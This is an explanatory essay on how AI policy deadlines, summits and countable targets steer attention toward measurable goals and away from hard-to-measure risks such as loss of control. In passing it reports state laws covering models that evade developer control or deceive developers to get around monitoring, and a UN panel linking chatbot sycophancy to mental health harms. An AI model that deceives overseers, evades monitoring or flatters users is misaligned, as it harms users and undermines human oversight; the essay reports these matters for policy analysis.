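# How deadlines and target years shape which AI risks get attention

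## What dates is AI policy tied to, and what kinds of risk compete for attention?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is what governments do to promote AI and limit its harms, through laws, spending, technical standards and international agreements. Much of it is tied to dates. Governments have promised results by 2030, leaders and ministers meet at an AI summit roughly once a year, candidates campaign toward election days, and lawmakers write start dates into statutes. Some people who work on AI safety suspect that these dates draw attention away from some of the most serious dangers. An official who must show a result by a certain day has reason to choose work that will produce one in time, and work on those dangers may produce nothing to show even if it goes well.

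In political science, the "policy agenda" is the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time. The list is short mainly because senior officials have limited time. A government can hire more analysts, but it has only one head, and the largest decisions tend to wait for that person. Legislatures sit for a limited number of days, and a committee that handles AI usually handles several other subjects.

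The summer of 2026 illustrates how little time each AI issue can get at international meetings. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes a run of these meetings held within about six weeks. In June, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met AI executives over one working lunch, which had to cover regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. The leaders adopted a declaration on children's online safety, but their texts left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting framework for AI, which had been updated only the month before.

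In July the United Nations (UN) held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where 193 member states had two days to cover four broad themes. Safety shared one theme with security and trustworthiness. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first (roughly, helping countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use and govern AI), while most other groups ranked safety first. So which topics make a short list depends partly on who draws it up, even without a deadline.

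### Four kinds of date

A target year is a year by which governments promise a stated result. The best known is 2030, the deadline for the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals on poverty, health, education, climate and other matters that UN members adopted in 2015. Governments usually set target years jointly, but a single official can propose one, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres did in July 2026 when he urged that all AI data centers run on renewable energy by 2030. A country that misses a target year gets a poor progress report but no fine. Governments then tend to write new goals with a later year, as they did when the Sustainable Development Goals replaced a set that ran to 2015.

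The host country sets the date of each AI summit. The first was at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, followed by Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The fifth will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), citing the Emirati state news agency, reports that the United Arab Emirates will co-chair that meeting and host the next one in 2028. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) describes the series as annual, which is about right on average, but the gap has grown every time: about six months from Bletchley to Seoul, nine to Paris, twelve to New Delhi and sixteen to Geneva.

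No treaty obliges a host to keep to a schedule or continue the previous host's unfinished work. The Swiss government has chosen its own theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities, which are using AI for prosperity and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. A government that stays away or neglects what it signed risks little more than embarrassment. The UN's dialogue has a somewhat stronger formal basis because the General Assembly created it, but Tanner and colleagues note that its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

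Elections are the hardest dates to move, at least in the United States. Federal law sets the presidential vote for the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, which is 7 November in 2028, and the Constitution ends the president's term on the following 20 January. In many parliamentary systems, by contrast, a prime minister can call the vote early. Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by the end of its two-year term, and a new president can cancel a predecessor's orders, as Donald Trump did in June 2026 when he replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security.

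Legal deadlines are the dates that can be enforced. Two of them, in New York and Illinois, fall on 1 January 2027. Both concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two states' laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, such a developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a summary of any risk assessment of its internal use of models, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a developer that fails to file its registration statement faces a fine of $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General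 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the registration portal had opened and that the attorney general was hiring an enforcement team. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same maximum fines.

Legislators have also moved these dates. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on 19 March 2026. The New York State Senate's amending bill replaced this with 1 January 2027, a delay of just over nine months. In Illinois, the Daily Herald, a newspaper in the Chicago suburbs, reported that lawmakers had pushed the effective date from 2027 to 2028, but the final Act delays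 only some duties. It still takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must register and all frontier developers must start reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor each year begin in 2028. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems (such as those that screen job applicants) by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, while letting the Act's transparency rules start on time.

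Legal deadlines are the only dates that carry fines, but lawmakers postponed them in all three of these cases, though in New York the governor signed the change about a week after the original date had passed. Three cases are too few to support a rule, and a postponement can be sensible when the technical standards or the enforcement staff are not ready. Still, the cases show that legal deadlines can move, so they should not be assumed to be firmer than summit dates.

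Some duties in the two state laws depend on events rather than calendar dates. The 72-hour clock starts when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, and a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model.

The main dates ahead, as of December 2026:

| Date | What happens | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect; last day for large developers to register | Legal deadline |
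| 1 January 2027 | Illinois's Act takes effect, with registration and incident reporting | Legal deadline |
| May 2027 | Second session of the UN Global Dialogue, New York | Recurring summit |
| 21–22 June 2027 | AI summit, Geneva | Recurring summit |
| December 2027 | EU duties for high-risk AI systems begin, after the 16-month deferral | Legal deadline |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois frameworks and yearly audits begin; New York's first public-safety report on incidents falls due | Legal deadline |
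| 2028 | AI summit, United Arab Emirates | Recurring summit |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | Election |
| 2030 | Sustainable Development Goals; the UN chief's proposed goal for data centers | Target year |

### Near or far, easy or hard to measure

The labels "near-term" and "long-term", which people often use to sort AI risks, mix up how soon a harm would arrive with how easily anyone could count it.

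AI adoption is a goal and not a risk, but it is a useful starting point. It is happening now, and a statistical office can measure it by asking firms whether they use AI. Deepfake fraud, in which criminals use AI-made voices or video to impersonate someone, is also happening now. Banks and police record the losses, but with a fair amount of error, because some victims never report the fraud and investigators cannot always tell whether AI played a part. Data centers' electricity use in 2030 is a few years off, but it will be very easy to measure because utilities meter it.

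Gradual concentration of power, in which control over the economy or the state passes step by step to whoever controls the strongest AI, may already have begun, but it is hard to measure. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts whose first report informed the Geneva dialogue, found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Those shares worry many governments, but they indicate only where the machines are. There is no agreed indicator of who can use them to make decisions that nobody else can contest.

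Loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop it, is probably the hardest risk to measure because there is little or no past record to extrapolate from. It is also the standard example of a "long-term" risk, but that name is now misleading. Many researchers expect severe risks from AI within a few years, before the 2030 goals fall due, while others expect a much longer wait. "Long-term" here usually means that the timing and likelihood are uncertain, and a reader who takes it to mean "distant" will misunderstand much of the debate.

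If loss of control is off the agenda because it seems far away, shorter forecasts should lead officials to take it up. If the obstacle is that there is nothing to count, the risk could stay a low priority even when credible people expect it within two years. The second possibility seems more troubling because better forecasting would not fix it.

Tanner and colleagues summarise the UN panel as arguing that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. The panel estimated that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, the tasks would grow about five- to sixteen-fold in the sixteen months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits, though this is a simple extrapolation and the trend could speed up or slow down.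 A host that settles its programme a year ahead is therefore planning for models quite different from those its guests will be using.

### Benefits, harms and the claim under test

Arguments about "short-termism" tend not to separate near-term benefits from near-term harms. The benefits include adoption, investment and better public services. The harms are those already happening or soon observable, such as fraud, discrimination or job loss. A dated agenda could favour the benefits and neglect the harms. A minister who wants an announcement for a summit will find it easier to launch a training programme than to report that fewer people lost their savings to cloned voices. If so, people worried about discrimination and people worried about loss of control have both lost attention to adoption, and it would be wrong to say that the first group crowded out the second.

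Near-term harms do sometimes get policymakers' attention. The G7 leaders' declaration on children is one example, and Guterres proposed an AI child safety pledge at the Geneva dialogue. Other current harms are hard to count. The UN panel documented links between chatbots' sycophancy (their tendency to flatter and agree with users) and severe mental health harms, but those links don't give governments a yearly figure they could promise to halve.

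The claim under test is that when AI policy is tied to fixed dates, officials give more attention to results they can count before the date, and less to dangers that are severe, uncertain and hard to measure, than they would without the date. That comparison is hard to establish. Finding that discussion at a summit was mostly about investment is not enough, since the same governments might have focused on investment anyway.

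The claim that deadlines draw attention away from hard-to-measure risks would be weaker if an approaching date had moved one of those risks up the agenda. It would also be weaker if the same risks were neglected in places or periods with no pressing date, since that would point to other causes, such as commercial rivalry between the United States and China, company lobbying, or a change of government. Fast enough growth in attention to AI would weaken it too, because no risk would have to lose attention for another to gain it. Evidence that near-term priorities deserve their place would help show whether the shift in attention does harm, but the shift could be justified and still be real.

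Policy with fixed dates can apparently address risks that are hard to measure. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect on 1 January 2027 define catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", where that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. These risks are about as hard to measure as AI risks get. But the laws mostly require companies to file a registration form, publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, and an enforcement office can check whether those documents arrived far more easily than whether a model is under control.

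## How does a date move one issue up the agenda and another down?

An approaching date gives officials a reason to work on one subject now, and if their time is limited, another subject has to wait. Political scientists have some evidence that dates prompt officials to act. The claim that other subjects wait as a result is mostly an inference from how little time officials have, and it needs more care.

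### Windows that open on schedule

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) deals with the US federal government. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps because a statistic worsens or a disaster happens. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration and shifts in the national mood. An issue gets a serious chance when somebody connects a recognised problem to a ready proposal when the politics allow it. Kingdon called that moment a policy window, and the people who make the connection policy entrepreneurs. They can be legislators, officials, lobbyists or academics.

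A policy window can open by accident, as when an airliner crashes, or on a schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal or a budget falls due. Kingdon thought regular cycles explained much of what reaches the agenda. Either way, open windows are "small and scarce", and anyone who misses one has to wait for the next.

A deadline determines when legislators will consider a subject, but not which issues they will take up. Suppose a law paying for public AI computing centres expires in June 2028. Legislators must renew it, amend it or let it lapse, so for a few months they will read proposals about computing centres that they would have ignored a year earlier. Someone who wants operators to report very large training runs could ask for that as a condition of renewal, but would need a drafted clause, a cost estimate and a sponsor by the spring. If experts still disagree about how to reduce a danger,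 they have no proposal to submit, and legislators may not address the danger even if all of them are worried about it.

This probably puts hard-to-measure risks at a disadvantage, because work on them is less likely to be ready by the date. That would be true even if officials had no preference for results they can count.

### A test in the Canadian Parliament

Kingdon's account is still "a key reference point in the public policy literature" (*Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, Cairney and Jones, 2016). For a long time, researchers used it more than they tested it. *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett, 1998) noted that researchers had applied it to subjects as varied as American drug policy and European privatisation without checking it against data, and then tried to test it on Canada's federal Parliament.

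Howlett used the index to the House of Commons debates to count how often members raised six issues: acid rain, nuclear power, Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse and capital punishment. Howlett did this for each of 183 thirty-day periods from 1977 to 1992, and made similar counts for parliamentary committees and the press. Howlett then compared the counts with the dates of elections, budgets, throne speeches (in which a government announces its programme) and first ministers' conferences (meetings of the prime minister and the provincial premiers). Unemployment and violent crime rates served as rough measures of how bad some of the problems were.

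Howlett sorted Kingdon's policy windows into four types and looked for signs of each. The numbers in this table are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Type of window | How it opens | What Howlett found |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A scheduled event, such as a budget or a throne speech | Some link to scheduled events for all six issues |
| Spillover | Members are already discussing a related issue | Native affairs and the constitution rose and fell together (0.52); acid rain and nuclear power did so weakly (0.10); drugs and capital punishment did not |
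| Discretionary | Politicians pick up a matter of current public concern | Capital punishment followed newspaper coverage by two months (0.34); drug abuse weakly followed crime rates |
| Random | A crisis or accident | No evidence |

Howlett did not count individual windows, so the study gives no figure for the share that were routine. The conclusion that scheduled windows are the most frequent rests on how many issues showed signs of each type. All six showed signs of routine windows, and two showed signs of discretionary ones. Howlett also added up the mentions of all six issues and found that they tended to rise about six months before an election and again after it.

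The routine links are mostly weak, as Howlett acknowledged. Mentions of the six issues correlated with budgets, throne speeches and conferences at between 0.03 and 0.27. Even at 0.2, the timing of the event accounts for only about 4% of the variation in mentions. Howlett also used a generous cutoff, counting any correlation above 0.072 as significant, while the usual 95% threshold for 183 periods is about 0.145. Eight of the 18 correlations pass the usual threshold, compared with 15 under Howlett's, and drug abuse no longer has a significant link to any of the three events.

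Part of the pattern may reflect when Parliament sits. Members cannot mention acid rain in a month when the House is closed, so mentions of every issue should drop during a recess and recover afterward. A throne speech opens a new session, so it tends to come just before such a recovery.

The finding on random windows is the least convincing of the four. Howlett reasoned that unpredictable events would leave an irregular pattern in the mentions of an issue, looked for regular cycles instead, and found them in all six issues. But an issue can have a regular cycle and still jump once or twice because of a disaster. The study period includes the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and a search for cycles is a poor way to detect two isolated spikes.

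Soroka (1999), in *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited*, criticized the study and a companion article for their dataset, their use of statistics and their reading of the theories, and thought the theories themselves had empirical problems. They also disagreed about whether the four types of window are mutually exclusive. In the *Rejoinder to Stuart Soroka* (1999), Howlett replied that the types form a spectrum, so overlaps are to be expected. The 1998 article, however, had called the scheme a taxonomy. Howlett also defended the use of press coverage as a measure of public concern, and said the two articles were never meant to be definitive.

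A count of mentions is only a partial measure of government attention. Soroka's later study, *Agenda-setting dynamics in Canada* (2000), followed eight issues from 1985 to 1995 through parliamentary questions, committees, throne speeches, spending and legislation. Government attention in one of these places was only loosely related to attention in the others, and Soroka concluded that no single measure of the policy agenda is adequate. Howlett had also noted that members may raise many issues on which the government never acts. The Canadian evidence therefore supports the modest claim that members talk somewhat more about some issues around scheduled events, but it is much less informative about what governments then do.

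### Undated items get the places that are left

Kingdon's ideas about schedules owe much to Jack Walker. Walker's *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate* (1977) separates the items that senators choose to take up from those they have little choice about, such as yearly spending bills and programmes whose legal authority is about to run out. Senators can choose freely only in the time left after the obligatory work.

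That matters because total attention is limited, as Signé (2026) stresses in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner base their theory of policy change on the same limit. They argue that a government can handle many issues at once by leaving them to specialised agencies and committees, but its top leaders deal with issues more or less one at a time. Most policies therefore change little from year to year, but when an issue reaches the top, policy on it may change a lot in a short period.

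A hypothetical office can take up only twelve items a year. Nine of them have dates, such as a report to the legislature, a summit to prepare, or a rule that a statute requires by March. The office gives the other three places to the undated items it thinks matter most. Then the legislature adds three dated duties, which leave no room for undated items. Nobody compared the undated items with the dated ones and decided that they were less important.

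If an office has room for 12 items and nine are dated, three new dated duties increase its dated work by a third and remove all its undated work. More generally, if an office has room for K items and already has D dated ones, d new dated duties remove a fraction d/(K − D) of its undated work, until none is left. In the 12-item office, one new dated duty removes an eighth of the undated work if four items are already dated, and a third if nine are.

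Emergencies make undated work more fragile still, because the office cannot easily take time from a duty with a legal deadline. It takes the time from whatever can wait:

| Situation | Room for | Dated items | Emergencies | Left for undated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 12 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Year with two emergencies | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Three new dated duties | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Three new duties that need a third of a place each | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
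| Three new duties and a quarter more capacity | 15 | 12 | 0 | 3 |

The last two rows show how much the result depends on the assumptions. Some dated duties are small, and a legislature that adds duties can also add staff. Offices can do a dated duty badly or miss it, and legislators can move the date, as several have already done with AI laws.

Whether this displacement does harm depends on which issues lack dates. If the office ranked all fifteen candidates by importance and ignored dates, it would drop the bottom three. Instead, it drops the three undated ones, wherever they rank. If legislators mostly attach dates to important issues, the office will drop nearly the same issues either way. The harm comes when an undated issue ranks second or third and nobody in the office has the job of noticing.

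Jones and Baumgartner's distinction between agencies and top leaders suggests which AI risks depend most on leaders' attention. Specialised agencies already handle many near-term harms. Consumer protection agencies deal with fraud and equality bodies deal with discrimination in hiring, so that work can continue when ministers are busy with other issues. Loss of control fits existing agencies less well, though a few governments now have AI safety institutes. The larger decisions it might call for, such as blocking a training run or negotiating limits with another country, would need a head of government, who can attend to only a few issues at a time. This is an inference from the theory, and testing it would require looking at how particular governments assign the work.

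### What people do as the deadline gets close

Two lines of laboratory research suggest that a date's influence varies over the time before it and can be stronger than the stakes justify.

In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988), pairs of people negotiated anonymously over how to divide their chances of winning a prize, and got nothing if they had not agreed when time ran out. Agreements bunched in the final moments. Changing the terms of the game changed the bargains people struck but had little effect on the bunching. Something similar happened in one sample of court cases that Williams studied in 1983, where the parties settled 70% in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day itself.

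The usual explanation is that if neither side loses anything by waiting, neither gains by conceding early, and whoever makes the last offer can leave the other side to choose between a poor deal and none. More time pressure does not reliably produce better results. Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019), in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, varied the pressure in a game with a cue that pointed towards a two-thirds to one-third split. First proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar at every level of pressure, but under more pressure, more pairs made a deal at the last moment and more failed to agree at all.

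If summits and legislation work like this, senior officials spend the most time on a deadline just before it arrives, when negotiators are settling the final points, so unrelated issues are least likely to be heard then. Issues under negotiation can also lose out. People in the experiments had one thing to divide, but a summit declaration covers many topics, and with hours left the quickest way to reach agreement may be to cut the paragraph still in dispute. This is a guess about how the effect carries over, since the experiments did not test it.

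The second line of research concerns individual choice. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) asked whether people prefer urgent tasks to more valuable ones even when they have no good reason to. Normally they do have good reasons, since urgent tasks are often easier, the reward may be more certain, and people can do the important task afterwards. Across five experiments, the researchers tried to remove such reasons and still found a preference for urgency.

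In one experiment with 124 people, described in the Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, researchers offered a choice between two product reviews, one paying three chocolates and the other five. Only 13.3% chose the smaller reward, according to the marketing newsletter Why We Buy. More people chose it in a second group, which was told it had 10 minutes to complete the task with the smaller reward and 24 hours for the other. In another version, Government Executive (2018) reported, some people chose an urgent task that paid a $20 gift card over one that paid $25. The task took about three minutes, so the 10-minute limit made it feel urgent without really restricting anyone.

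In the experiments, the share of people who made the worse choice rose, but that doesn't mean most people chose badly. Writing reviews to earn chocolates is also very different from working in a ministry. An official who meets a statutory deadline first is usually behaving sensibly, since missing it has consequences. The experiments are more relevant to dates that carry no penalty, such as a summit or a target year. Officials may treat those as more binding than they are, even if they also have sound reasons for meeting them. The effect seems fairly easy to weaken. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that it shrank when the researchers reminded people of the rewards as they chose. An office might reduce the bias by writing down what each item is worth and looking at the list when it plans its month, though this would not ease the shortage of places on the agenda.

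### Attention that arrives without a date

An undated issue can still reach the agenda if an event draws attention to it, but that attention tends to fade. Anthony Downs described this pattern in a 1972 essay on environmental policy, and *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) sets out its five stages. In the first, the problem exists but the public pays no attention. In the second, people discover it with alarm and some enthusiasm about solving it. In the third, they learn what real progress would cost, and in the fourth, their interest gradually declines. In the fifth, the problem is no longer the centre of attention, whether or not anyone has solved it.

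Downs thought a problem was more likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, if the arrangements that caused it benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it was not, or was no longer, exciting in itself. Discrimination by hiring software fits that description quite well. Loss of control fits less well, since it could affect everyone and is hardly dull. But there are few actual victims for the public to hear about, and people can get used to a frightening forecast.

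*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* compared public concern with the activity of US federal organisations and found that the activity peaked with public concern or immediately afterwards. So an issue without a date may have only a short time in which officials will set something up to address it.

A budget or an annual report recurs even when the public has lost interest. If officials use a burst of alarm to create a recurring duty, the issue can stay on the agenda after the alarm fades. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) criticised Downs on roughly these grounds, for neglecting how new institutions can sustain attention. Once the alarm fades, an issue without such a duty goes back to competing for the places that recurring items leave open.

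### Does one issue's gain have to be another's loss?

In the twelve-item office, attention is zero-sum, so one issue can gain only what others lose. Howlett's Canadian figures give some reason to doubt that attention works this way. All 18 correlations between the six issues and the scheduled events were positive. If a budget or throne speech had brought some issues forward at the expense of the others, some correlations should have been negative. The issues that lost attention may have been among the many Howlett did not track, or the parliamentary calendar may have raised attention to everything at once. The spillover result also counts against a strict trade-off. Talk about the constitution seems to have gone with more talk about Native affairs, so an issue without a date can sometimes gain attention along with a dated one.

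In AI, the best-known version of the zero-sum argument runs opposite to the claim about deadlines. Critics say that talk of human extinction takes attention away from harms happening now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes this line as an example of the wish to push the subject aside.

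Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that argument on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants and the third had 4,800, all American. The second had 3,000, split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large the impact would be.

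Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms, by 0.18. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

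One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing, the probability of getting such a result by chance was 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The third experiment, designed partly to check whether such results would hold up, found a small rise of 0.11 that could easily be chance. Its figures imply an effect somewhere between a drop of roughly 0.2 points and a rise of roughly 0.4, so a drop of 0.42 is unlikely. However, the third experiment had no British participants, so an effect specific to the United Kingdom remains possible. The overall conclusion of little or no distraction still looks right for American readers.

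People may worry more about one AI risk because they are worrying more about AI in general. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT raised interest and investment in AI, which in turn led to more concern about existential risk. When interest in AI as a whole is growing, attention to two different risks can rise at the same time.

These findings are hard to extend to officials. Participants could rate both bias in hiring and extinction a nine, but an official with one free place on the agenda has to choose between them. The first two experiments also asked people to rank issues, which is closer to an official's choice, but Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion about distraction rests on the ratings. The experiments measured reactions to a handful of headlines, whereas a civil servant's priorities form over months of meetings.

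The experiments can show that a person's concern is not a fixed quantity. Officials, too, can probably become more worried about loss of control without becoming less worried about fraud. The survey also gives politicians little reason to fear that talking about extreme risks will make the public indifferent to present ones, though how voters reward the prevention of harm is a separate question. So if dates crowd issues out, the cause is more likely to be a shortage of hours and staff than of concern.

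*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Their argument concerns institutions, so a survey of the public cannot refute it.

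The claim about deadlines needs a different test, on officials and in the other direction. Researchers could compare an office's undated work before and after it receives new dated duties with that of a similar office that received none. They would need to measure staff time, spending and published rules as well as speeches, because Soroka found that these can change independently.

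## Why do goals that can be counted displace goals that cannot?

When a government promises a result by a certain year, people need a way to tell that year whether it kept the promise. They could check a promise that half of all firms will use AI by 2030, but not a promise that AI will be under reliable human control by then, because two well-informed experts could examine the same systems in 2030 and disagree. So a dated goal needs an indicator, meaning a number or a yes-or-no fact that all sides accept as evidence of success.

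*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes government by targets as a form of control in which officials specify a measurable result in advance, someone monitors performance against it, and consequences follow from the findings. Officials cannot specify such a result for a goal that has no indicator. They can drop the goal, leave it undated, or pick something countable close to it, as UN members did when they chose indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals.

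Indicators also vary in quality. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials", which give a reliable reading, and "tin openers", which only give a reason to investigate. A hospital's crude death rate is a tin opener, since a high rate may reflect poor care or very sick patients. Some results have no usable data.

### Two tasks and one measure

In the twelve-item office described earlier, a dated duty pushed out an undated one. A countable goal can also push out an uncountable one with the same date and importance, because only the countable one earns anyone credit. The standard account is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom. Earlier models mostly gave a worker one task, so a bigger bonus meant more work, and its main drawback was riskier pay for the worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks that draw on the same effort.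 Their first example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect the teacher to spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest version concerns a builder renovating a house. Call x the effort the builder puts into finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and y the effort put into courtesy, good advice and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot. The builder's personal cost depends only on the total, x + y. The pay is a fixed fee plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. The job's value to the homeowner is B(x, y), and they assume that B(x, 0) = 0, so a punctual job done with no care is worthless.

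If the bonus rate α is zero, the builder still does some work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will work up to a point without extra pay and do not mind how they divide that work between tasks. The homeowner can therefore ask for the best mix of x and y and get it. If α is positive, however small, moving an hour from y to x raises the builder's pay without making the work harder, so the builder moves every hour. Total effort goes up, but y falls to zero, and so does the value of the job. The homeowner therefore does best to pay no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

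Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and such bonuses are normal in commercial construction. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can specify quality and check it.

The result is this stark because of two assumptions. One is that the builder does not care how the hours are divided. A builder who took pride in careful work would probably ignore a small bonus, though perhaps not a large one. The other is that the two tasks compete for effort. In the general version of the model, the size of the best bonus depends on

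B_x − B_y × (C_xy / C_yy)

where B_x and B_y are the values of a little more effort on each task, C_xy is how much effort on x raises the cost of a little more effort on y, and C_yy is how fast that cost rises as y itself grows. If the tasks compete, C_xy is positive and the best bonus shrinks. If work on one makes the other easier, C_xy is negative and the best bonus grows. A lot of the disagreement about targets comes down to the sign of C_xy in the case at hand.

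Governments rarely pay officials by results, so comparing a minister's target to a builder's bonus is an analogy. A minister's reward is credit on the target date, and a senior manager's is a better career. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy that needs no new measure, in which an employer with two workers puts the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into the other, and offers strong rewards only in the first. In government, that might mean a separate office for the goal that cannot be counted, with a budget that the target's managers cannot take money from.

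### An illustration with ten units of staff time

In an invented example, a department has ten units of staff time and spends x on a measured goal and y on an unmeasured one. The goals matter equally and each has diminishing returns, with a total value of √x + √y. An even split gives √5 + √5, or 4.47. If a target leads the department to put all ten units into the measured goal, the value falls 29% to √10, or 3.16. The progress report on the target date will still look excellent, because effort on the measured goal has doubled.

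A target might also get people to work harder, which is usually the point of having one. With everything on x, the department would need 20 units to get back to 4.47, since √20 is 4.47. So the target breaks even only if it doubles total effort. A partial shift is much less costly:

| Share of effort on x and y | Value of ten units | Units needed to match an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 4.47 | 10 |
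| 80% and 20% | 4.24 | 11.1 |
| 90% and 10% | 4.00 | 12.5 |
| 100% and 0% | 3.16 | 20 |

Most of the loss comes from moving the last unit or two away from y. A target that shifts some of a department's work towards x may therefore be worth having, but probably not if it leaves nobody working on y.

The result also depends on how much the unmeasured goal matters. If the value is √x + k√y, a department that moves all its effort to x needs 1 + k² times as much effort to match the best split of the original amount. That is five times the effort if y counts double (k = 2), and 25% more if y counts half as much as x (k = ½). If y is essential, as in the builder's case, no amount of extra effort on x can make up for losing it. With a value of √(xy), for instance, an even split of ten units gives 5, and any amount put into x alone gives zero.

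### When the number stops tracking the goal

In the illustration the measure stays accurate. Staff do make more progress on x, and the problem is what happens to y. Goodhart's law describes a different problem, in which the measure stops being informative. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse" when officials start using it to control people's behaviour. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

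When people know how others will use a number, they change what they do or change the number. Bevan and Hood give the extreme case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths in general practices, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But if the check had been in use at the time, with a published threshold, Bevan and Hood think Shipman would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

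They also describe three kinds of gaming that were common in Soviet industry. Managers avoid beating a target by much, because planners will raise next year's to match. Good performers let their results slip towards the target, since they get nothing for exceeding it. And managers hit the target at the expense of things nobody measures, such as quality.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the early 2000s, England ran something close to a large test of this. Patients in its tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) had long waited a year or more for some non-emergency operations. In 2000 the government promised to cut the maximum wait in steps, from 18 months in March 2001 to six months by the end of 2005. From 2001 it published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each NHS organisation, based on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most. Managers of poorly rated hospitals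 could lose their jobs, while well-rated hospitals got more freedom. Bevan and Hood call this regime "targets and terror".

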